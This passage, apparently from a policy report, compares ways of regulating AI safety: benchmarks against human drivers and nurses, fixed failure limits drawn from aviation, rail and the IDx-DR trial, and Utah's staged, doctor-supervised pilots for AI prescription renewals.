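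- The results apply only to Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out that no other major robotaxi company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others.
- The cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes.

The IIHS study also provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. The company still doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles to detect a difference.

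### Who gets hurt, and who is responsible

Automated cars could reduce total deaths while killing more people in one group. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and that automated cars would kill 30 occupants and 60 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 90, so the cars would have a positive risk balance, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Many of those pedestrians would never have chosen to ride in such a car.

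Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. In the company's data, rear-end collisions make up about half of its injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human benchmark's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash can make up a larger share without becoming more common, if it falls by less than the total. This happened with Waymo, whose injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections but only 48% for rear-end collisions.

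The IIHS ratio of 1.19 for cyclists is based on three crashes, and the interval is so wide that the risk could have fallen by more than half or tripled. Waymo's larger dataset is more reassuring, with nine crashes that injured cyclists compared with 65 expected from the human benchmark. With reductions of this size, almost everyone benefits. A car that is only slightly safer overall could more easily increase the risk for one group. Under the draft British principles, manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

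Responsibility is harder to handle with a safety standard. The police can charge a drunk driver who kills someone, but when an automated car kills someone, the fault may lie with the software, a sensor, a remote assistant or whoever decided to release the car. The British draft helps by making one regulated organisation responsible for keeping each authorised vehicle up to standard. A stricter safety standard would reduce the number of victims, but it would be just as hard to find out whom to blame for the remaining crashes. This difficulty is a good reason to change liability law but only a weak reason to demand a lower crash rate.

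### How much safer people want the cars to be

Trust can also collapse after a single crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then a Waymo rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues say the two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes. But Cruise had also failed to report its crash fully to the federal regulator, which no safety margin would have prevented.

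Several researchers have tried to measure how much safety the public wants. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* The respondents were in Tianjin, China, according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018). They read about traffic risks of various sizes, expressed as deaths per kilometre or per head of population, and rated each on a four-point scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". Some judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones.

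Liu and colleagues then modelled how the acceptance rate fell as the logarithm of the risk rose, which let them find the risk from a self-driving car that people would accept as readily as a given risk from a human driver. They concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe to be tolerable. ASIS International calculated that this would mean about three to five traffic deaths per 100,000 people, compared with a global rate of 17.4. On a stricter criterion, half the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of today's. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers stressed that a single survey was not conclusive.

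By the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars are about five times as safe as human drivers in injury crashes and about three times as safe in all crashes. They would therefore meet the demand only when judged by injury crashes, whereas Liu and colleagues used deaths as their measure.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants and found evidence that two biases lie behind such demands. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it outperforms people. The other is illusory superiority. Most drivers think they drive better than average, so a car that beats the average driver doesn't seem good enough to replace them. Shariff and colleagues found that these biases were hard to overcome and made people unwilling to adopt self-driving cars without extremely high safety standards.

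More recent British research found milder views. In six workshops for the Department for Transport, participants gave moderate support to the careful and competent standard, and their support grew once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. They tended to describe good driving by how a driver behaves, and seldom by crash rates. People who have never thought in terms of crash rates may not have a firm view about whether a car should be twice or five times as safe, and their answers may depend heavily on how a survey words the question.

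### Should these preferences bind a regulator?

There is a reasonable case for requiring automated cars to be safer than human drivers. Automated cars impose risks on everyone who uses the road, and in a democracy those people should have some say in how much risk is acceptable. If a regulator ignores them, a single crash may lead to a ban. *Acceptable Risk of Self-Driving Vehicles* argues that self-driving cars will probably have to be demonstrably safer than human-driven ones, even though the traditional rule is that people will accept a new technology's risks if they are no greater than those of an existing technology with similar benefits.

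Yet a regulator that adopted the Tianjin figure as a rule would have to refuse a car that killed half as many people as human drivers do, and would struggle to explain that decision to the families of those who died as a result.

Shariff and colleagues asked what would persuade consumers to use self-driving cars. Someone who doesn't want to ride in one can decline, so their reluctance gives the regulator no reason to stop other people from riding. Pedestrians and cyclists can't opt out in the same way, so their views deserve more weight than those of potential passengers.

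Believing that one drives better than average is also less foolish than it sounds. In the example with careful and dangerous drivers, 90% of the driving was safer than average because a small minority caused so many of the crashes. A careful driver who switched to an automated car of only average safety would therefore face more risk. A regulator can address that concern by comparing the AI with a careful and competent driver, but it has much less reason to act on a general dislike of software.

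### The cost of waiting

The main objection to a stricter standard is that people die while everyone waits for better cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared policies that would allow automated cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Under nearly every assumption they tested about how fast the cars would spread and improve, allowing them at 10% saved more lives than waiting. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Waymo cites the research to explain why companies shouldn't wait until the technology is perfect.

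A simpler calculation explains this result. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year in some country, and automated cars could take over a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If the safer cars are ten years away, waiting for them would mean 4,000 more deaths over the decade than deploying the early cars now. If the early cars would have improved steadily from 10% to 90% safer in that time, waiting would mean about 20,000 more deaths.

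Waiting is never the better choice in this calculation, because the calculation assumes that the early cars are safer than human drivers and that releasing them does no damage to what comes later. Both assumptions can be challenged.

The cars may not be safer. If a regulator believes they are 10% safer when they are 10% more dangerous, early release causes 400 extra deaths a year instead of preventing 400. The gap between the two San Francisco benchmarks shows how easily a regulator could make this mistake. One fault in the software could also affect every car at once.

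Early release may also provoke a backlash. If a terrible crash led to a ban that delayed the much safer cars by 14 months, the delay would cancel the 4,000 lives saved by early release. This objection is weaker if the early cars improve steadily, because the ban would then have to cause a delay of more than five and a half years to cancel the benefit.

The case for early release also depends on how much companies can learn only by running cars on public roads without a driver. If they can learn most of the same things from simulation and supervised driving, waiting would slow the cars' improvement less.

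Finally, cheap robotaxis might lead people to travel more. Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population. A fleet that is 10% safer per mile loses its advantage if it drives 11% more miles than the cars it replaces. With Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, the fleet would have to drive more than five times as many miles.

The argument from delay is therefore convincing for a company with Waymo's record, whose cars would pass most versions of the stricter standard anyway. It is much less convincing for a company that says its cars are 10% safer, because an advantage that small is within the benchmarks' margin of error.

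## The case for a fixed limit on failures

A regulator could avoid arguments about human benchmarks by setting a fixed limit on how often an AI system may fail. Every system would have to meet that limit, however well or badly people now do the same work.

Human performance is hard to use as a benchmark, partly because it varies. Undertriage differed threefold between the Californian emergency departments, so the same AI system could be worse than the nurses in one and better than those in another. Often nobody knows the human error rate. The two estimates of San Francisco's human crash rate differ by a factor of five, and crashes are better recorded than most professional mistakes. Even a known rate may be unacceptably high. Triage missed 34% of critically ill patients in California, and a large enough study could find an AI system that missed 33% superior.

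A fixed limit also protects against biocreep, because a limit of 5% stays at 5% however many new systems follow one another.

### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known limit of this kind. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, sets a limit for each kind of failure according to the harm it would do:

| Failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
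|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously injured or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The catastrophic limit goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. To check a design against that total, engineers would have had to analyse every system together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

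(1 / 1,000,000) × 0.1 / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

Regulators wrote in *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European version of the guidance, that they had assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". The limit applies to each possible failure, so an aircraft with 300 possible failures, all exactly at the limit, would reach three times the original total. The FAA keeps its numbers because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, and it does not treat them as goals for the accident rate.

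This history weakens the claim that aviation regulators set their limit without a comparator. They based it on the accident record of existing aircraft, reasoning that new ones should do no worse, and nobody has updated that comparison since the 1960s.

The rule also requires manufacturers to design the aircraft so that no single failure causes a catastrophe. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

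The FAA sets no equivalent limit for pilots because it does not think it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. If a pilot has to respond to a failure, the manufacturer checks that the pilot will recognise the warning and won't be overloaded, and may then assume that the pilot responds correctly. This supports the case for a fixed limit, since a regulator has no pilot error rate to compare with the error rate of software that takes over a pilot's task. But it also means nobody knows how much safer than a pilot the software would have to be to meet the limit.

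The FAA treats software differently from mechanical parts. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, and if two valves fail independently, they can multiply the probabilities. A programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. Engineers often can't test a complex system in every possible state, and ordinary testing could hardly demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", in which the company writes down everything the software must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The checks have to be more rigorous when the consequences of an error would be worse.

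*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software developed under DO-178, the industry's standard for software development. Its source dates from 2011, and the claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the aircraft's nose down as designed, in response to a false reading from one sensor. The record is still impressive, but it is evidence for careful development, not for a measured failure rate.

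### Three railway principles

The European railway safety standard, EN 50126, describes a British, a French and a German principle for deciding how much risk to accept.

In Britain, risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The safety regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a railway must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

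The French principle GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Like positive risk balance for automated cars, it is a comparative standard with a margin of zero.

The German principle of minimum endogenous mortality starts from the natural death rate of children between 5 and 15, the age group least likely to die. The standard puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year, and a new system must not add noticeably to it. Assuming each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, each system may cause at most one-twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

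The three principles can lead to different conclusions about the same technology. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, or roughly 2.4 per 100,000. If automated cars replaced all human drivers and halved that number, they would easily satisfy the French principle but fail the German one, because 1.2 deaths per 100,000 is still above its limit. Under ALARP they would be tolerable, but their makers would have to keep improving them. A simple limit has no such requirement, so a developer whose system meets it has no further reason to make the system safer.

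### IDx-DR

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and refers patients with more than a mild form to a specialist.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics. They enrolled 900 people and could analyse the results of 819. Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed the patients' eyes for the system. Certified photographers then took better and wider images of the same eyes, which three expert readers at a specialist centre used to decide who had the disease.

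The AI detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After a statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The preset thresholds were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the trial reported that the AI exceeded both.

That is true of the estimates, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. The trial had to reject the hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and specificity below 77.5%. The higher figures were what the researchers assumed when they calculated the sample size. An observed sensitivity of about 81% would have been enough under the trial's rule for success. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity was above 85%, the trial would have needed roughly 890 patients with the disease instead of 198.

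Neither pair of numbers came with much justification. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes the thresholds as "reflecting anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". It doesn't explain why missing 15% or 25% of patients would be tolerable. The size of the trial therefore influenced the limit, much as it influences the margins that drug regulators accept.

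The same developer later tested a version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image of each eye instead of two. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the researchers again designed the study with the FDA's advice on the endpoints. They publicly registered the endpoints and hypotheses in March 2023, the month they began enrolling patients at eight American clinics.

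The FDA reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so later screenings would give the AI more chances to find cases it had missed. This would be more reassuring if each screening were an independent attempt. When researchers photographed 24 people ten times each, IDx-DR gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. A patient whom it misses today will probably be missed again until the disease gets worse. However, it detected the disease in 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was already threatened, so it would probably find most of the patients it had missed before they reached that stage.

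The trial did not compare IDx-DR with practising eye doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. If the FDA had asked the AI to match ophthalmologists, the result could have depended almost entirely on which study the agency chose. With a fixed threshold, the agency did not have to choose. If 75% is taken as the threshold, it was higher than all three detection rates, though only slightly higher than the best.

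Developers still test such systems this way. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) compared a newer detector with a panel of expert readers in three studies of more than 1,200 patients. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR's manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics use its system. The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, which is still unusual.

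### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl want regulators to set limits of this kind for high-risk AI in general. An authority would first set the highest failure probability it will accept, called δ, and the domain of use, which is the range of inputs for which the limit must hold. For a car's camera, the domain might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The developer must then show that the system's failure probability is no higher than δ. A regulator can repeat the test without access to the system's code, and the developer must repeat it after any major change.

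The second stage uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. For an automatic braking system, the test would work like this:

1. Take an image in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered copies that stay within the agreed domain.
3. For each copy, record how much confidence the system gives to its best wrong answer.
4. Fit a normal (bell-shaped) curve to these scores, and use it to calculate how often a wrong answer would be confident enough to count as a failure.
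5. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add an allowance for sampling error.

The system passes if the final figure is no higher than δ. Where there are several hazards, Levy and Perl weight each one by how often it occurs:

ω₁ × P₁ + ω₂ × P₂ + … ≤ δ,

where P is the failure probability under a given hazard and ω is how often the car meets it. Suppose that δ is 1 in 10,000. If glare is present 5% of the time and causes a failure in 1 image out of 1,000, it uses up half of the allowance. The figures are invented, because Levy and Perl describe the braking test without reporting any measurements from it.

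Step 4 is valid only if the scores follow a normal curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. When researchers tested language models on text with typing errors, the scores often did not. The method could still be accurate. In one case it estimated robustness at 94.44%, when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters if the limit is 5%, but Levy and Perl propose aviation's limit of one in a billion for the braking system, and the error is 1.7 million times as large as that. A lower limit also requires a larger sample. Even if the measured failure rate were close to zero, their formula for sampling error would require about 23,000 images to show with 99% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, and more than two quintillion to show that it is below one in a billion.

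If the scores don't fit a normal curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or changing the domain until they do. For a language model, a developer might replace words with synonyms instead of adding typing errors. The certificate would state what it left out, but changing the domain this way still undermines the first stage, in which the authority was supposed to choose the domain according to what the system will encounter, including users' typing errors.

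A more basic problem is that the test measures robustness to small changes in the input, not harm. It starts with images the system already gets right. A braking system that misses 20 out of 100 pedestrians in clear images could still get a perfect score, because the test discards those 20 and checks only how stable the answers are for the other 80.

The first stage of the scheme doesn't depend on the second. A regulator could fix a limit and a domain in advance, as Levy and Perl propose, and then count missed pedestrians directly.

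### Why the EU's AI Act has no number

EU product laws usually state only what a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards bodies. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined the AI Act, a standard on accuracy and robustness was still being drafted. They expect the standard to explain how developers should choose, measure and document their accuracy figures, but not to set an acceptable level. In most cases, developers will assess their own compliance.

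Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that "uniform thresholds cannot work", because an accuracy figure depends on several earlier choices. They mention a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. If 2 in every 1,000 moles were melanomas, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate, but it would never find a cancer. To set a meaningful limit, a regulator also has to choose the measure, weigh missed cancers against false alarms and decide which patients the test should include.

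The right level also depends on the system's job. If AI replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should outperform the dermatologist. If it only supplements visits to a family doctor, they think a less accurate system may be good enough.

These objections are convincing against a single limit for all AI, but not against a separate limit for each use. The thresholds for IDx-DR applied to one disease, one group of patients and one model of camera. The Act already requires developers to justify their choice of measures and to report accuracy for relevant groups of people, so regulators would have much of the information they need to set such limits.

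Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the standards were not ready. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million, but without a stated level of accuracy, an authority will find it hard to prove that a system's accuracy was not "appropriate".

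### When the limit keeps out the safer option

A fixed limit bars an AI system that is safer than the people it would replace if the system's failure rate falls between the limit and the human rate. If a regulator allowed triage systems to miss at most 10% of critically ill patients, it would have to reject one that missed 20%. In departments like those in California, nurses would go on missing 34%, which is 140 more in every 1,000 critically ill patients than the rejected system would miss.

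The same problem arises when many people get no professional help. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. Suppose that 450 out of 1,000 people with retinopathy see an ophthalmologist, who detects 73% of cases, or about 330. An AI system in the family doctor's office with a sensitivity of only 60% would find 600 if it examined all 1,000, yet it would fall short of both thresholds for IDx-DR.

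A limit can also be too lenient. If a clinic's specialists miss 5% of cases, an AI system that misses 20% would satisfy a limit of 25% even though it misses four times as many cases as they do.

Supporters can answer that the limit should apply to people too. A hospital that misses a third of its critically ill patients ought to improve, whether or not it uses AI. But a regulator can't close every emergency department that exceeds the limit, and an AI system rejected for exceeding it may be the quickest way to improve them.

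Aviation avoids most of this difficulty because when a regulator rejects a new aircraft, passengers keep flying on existing ones, which have a good safety record. A fixed limit is therefore easier to defend for a new activity that people can do without, or for a service that is already very safe, than for necessary work that people often do badly.

A regulator could make an exception for a system that exceeds the limit but is clearly safer than the care patients would otherwise get. That would answer the strongest objection to fixed limits, but the regulator would then have to measure human performance. The regulator could also add a comparative test for systems that meet the limit, so that a clinic with excellent specialists doesn't replace them with a much worse system. With either change, the limit would still be useful where nobody has a reliable estimate of the human error rate, as with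 the pilots.

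## The case for staged authorisation under supervision

Hospitals give trainee doctors independence gradually. Senior doctors check all of a trainee's decisions at first, then some, and eventually very few. Supporters of staged authorisation would treat an AI system the same way. They doubt that any threshold, whether fixed or based on professionals' performance, can show in advance whether a system is safe, because nobody yet knows who will use it or what they will forget to tell it.

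Under close supervision, a doctor can stop an AI system's bad decision before it reaches the patient, so a regulator can learn how the system behaves with real patients at little risk to them. The regulator loosens the supervision only if the results are good.

Utah is trying staged authorisation with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots start under supervision and leave it "on evidence, not on schedule".

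### Doctronic's agreement

The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot. Both sides signed it in October 2025, although the document is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

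A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works and whether it has caused side effects, and asks about other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

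The agreement has three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

One of the benchmarks is how often the doctors agree with the AI, but the pilot agreement sets no minimum rate. The office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, so it doesn't need a minimum to stop Doctronic. But without one, nobody outside the office can tell what rate would be too low.

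The office has since changed the rule for leaving phase one. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office still has to approve the move. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* likewise describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

The change is an improvement, because under the old rule the AI could have qualified to renew blood thinners by renewing antihistamines. The same problem can still arise within a group. The original list put flecainide, a risky drug for irregular heartbeats, in the same class as ordinary blood pressure tablets. If 240 of the 250 prescriptions in a group are for its three most commonly prescribed drugs, the doctors learn very little about how the AI handles the rest.

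Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample of decisions in phase two, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review every decision. The office's list of changes to the contract doesn't include a smaller review. If the AI made a particular mistake with 1 patient in 200, a review of all 1,000 cases would include about five examples. A 10% sample would have a 60% chance of including none.

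### What the pass marks show

Legion Health uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the AI's decisions must match theirs in more than 98% of cases. Doctors then review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the AI must match them in more than 99%.

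Legion can therefore pass with up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Because these are samples, the true rates could be higher. Four disagreements in 250 is 1.6%, but the 95% interval extends to about 4%. Nine in 1,000 is 0.9%, and the interval extends to about 1.7%. To show with the same confidence that the true rates were below 2% in the first stage and 1% in the second, Legion would need no disagreements in the first 250 cases and no more than three in the next 1,000.

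The chance of passing depends on the true rate of disagreement:

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Less than 1% |
| 4% | 3% | Almost none |

The first stage would pass an AI with a true disagreement rate of 2% almost half the time, even though that rate is too high to deserve a pass. The second stage would nearly always fail it, which is a good reason to have more than one stage. But by then the AI would already have issued the 1,000 prescriptions, and a doctor would disagree with 20 of them on average. The second stage would also fail a good AI, with a true rate of exactly 1%, more often than not.

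A regulator could reduce both kinds of mistake by keeping the AI in the first stage for longer, but this would take up more of the doctors' time, which the AI is supposed to save.

### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, Utah's Department of Commerce released results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first did not approve, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the AI's recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

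For every 1,000 requests, that works out at roughly:

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed with the AI | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Utah has begun an independent review, and the state's slides for a licensing board list outside validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements to the pilot.

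The design of the second review also inflated the 97% figure. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the second doctor had reviewed every renewal and been just as strict as the first, each would have questioned 9%, and the published figures imply that 3% would have been questioned by both. Each would then have questioned another 6% that the other approved, so both would have approved only 85% of the renewals.

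By Legion's standard, Doctronic would have failed phase one on either published figure. With 91% agreement, it would have had about 22 disagreements in 250 renewals, when Legion is allowed four. With 97%, it would have had seven or eight. This doesn't mean that Doctronic's AI is worse than Legion's, because Doctronic handles a much wider range of drugs and its reviewers may be stricter. (The state's slides report that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the doctors.)

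The state and Doctronic drew different lessons from the cases where the AI was overly cautious. The state's slides describe the caution as good. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That change might well help patients, but the agreement rates describe the AI before any tuning. If Doctronic makes the AI less cautious, the AI should have to qualify again for at least some of its autonomy.

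### Why disagreement is not harm

A doctor can disagree with a renewal that would have done the patient no harm. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, doctors who questioned a renewal wanted more information, such as laboratory results, which in many cases would presumably have been normal. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that Doctronic had rated the disagreements for medical risk, and that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate".

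A pass mark based on agreement with doctors would count every disagreement against the AI, including those where the AI may be right and the doctor wrong. Doctronic's application cites a study of 500 online urgent-care visits, co-written by the company's founders. The AI and the doctor chose the same main diagnosis in 81% of the visits. Experts reviewed the cases in which the diagnoses differed and judged that the AI had performed better in 36.1% of them.

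Errors are more dangerous when the AI and the doctor agree on them. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, neither the AI nor the reviewer will know. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists other facts that can be missing from pharmacy records, including a recent pregnancy, a bad reaction to a single dose, and another doctor's decision to stop the drug.

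Suppose, for example, that an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions and doctors disagree with ten of the renewals, two of which would have caused harm. Five of the renewals they agree with are also harmful, because of a blood test result that neither the AI nor the doctor has seen. The agreement rate is 99%, but the AI's harm rate is 7 in 1,000, and the doctors' review would catch only two of the seven harmful renewals.

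An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. An AI's score drops as much for requesting an unnecessary blood test before renewing vitamin D as for renewing a blood thinner for a patient who reports signs of internal bleeding.

Measuring harm would require following patients after the renewal to see who became ill. Doctronic has to report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may not think to tell the company. The state said after three months that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is only weak evidence that the AI would be safe unsupervised, because a doctor had approved every prescription.

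### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. They also argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient who keeps renewing a drug without one may spend years on an outdated treatment.

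The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It invited the board to look at the results, including agreement rates, as they came in.

That is a good defence of phase one, but the main dispute is about what comes later. The American College of Physicians objected to the eventual aim of letting renewals go ahead without a doctor's approval, and argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe for independent use. Officials can fairly reply that they have not yet authorised independent use. But they had presented agreement rates to the board as evidence of the system's performance, and those rates can't resolve the board's concern about missing assessments.

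In its memorandum of 6 May, the office answered some of the medical criticism by pointing out that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's ideal. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill based on pharmacy records alone. The office concluded that Doctronic's patients would be in a comparable position to people who renew in these ways.

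This is close to a claim of non-inferiority, but it has no margin and no measured harm rate on either side. It compares the information available for each decision, not patient outcomes. Another weakness, acknowledged in the memorandum, is that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. A pharmacist may also know the patient, and an emergency refill in Utah is limited to 30 days or the last quantity supplied.

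The office required Doctronic only to recommend obtaining each patient's medical record or arranging a video appointment, and to record why patients declined. Its main reason was that requiring these steps might exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

It is still uncertain whether the pilot helps patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. If the AI prevented even a small share of those deaths, that benefit could justify some loss of accuracy in renewals. But after three months the office had no robust evidence of any benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. This order makes sense for protecting patients, but the state may have to decide whether the AI can work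 alone before knowing how much patients would gain.

The memorandum proposed stricter rules for risky drugs. Before renewing rivaroxaban, the blood thinner from the ROCKET AF trial, or two similar drugs, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, other medicines and planned operations. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. Patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have up-to-date laboratory results on file. The office has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from Doctronic's list.

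It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to self-insure.

### First prescriptions, and the position by December

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots. They cover initial prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

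The acne pilot goes furthest, because the AI diagnoses the patient and starts a new treatment. Nolla Health runs the pilot and charges from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The AI can prescribe only topical treatments. It must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The office calls these rules hard stops.

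Several of the terms are better than Doctronic's:

- At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription before it goes out.
- To reach the second stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, with no missed hard stops.
- Doctors then review cases weekly, after the prescriptions have gone out, and later check at least 10% of cases each month.
- Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription in advance.

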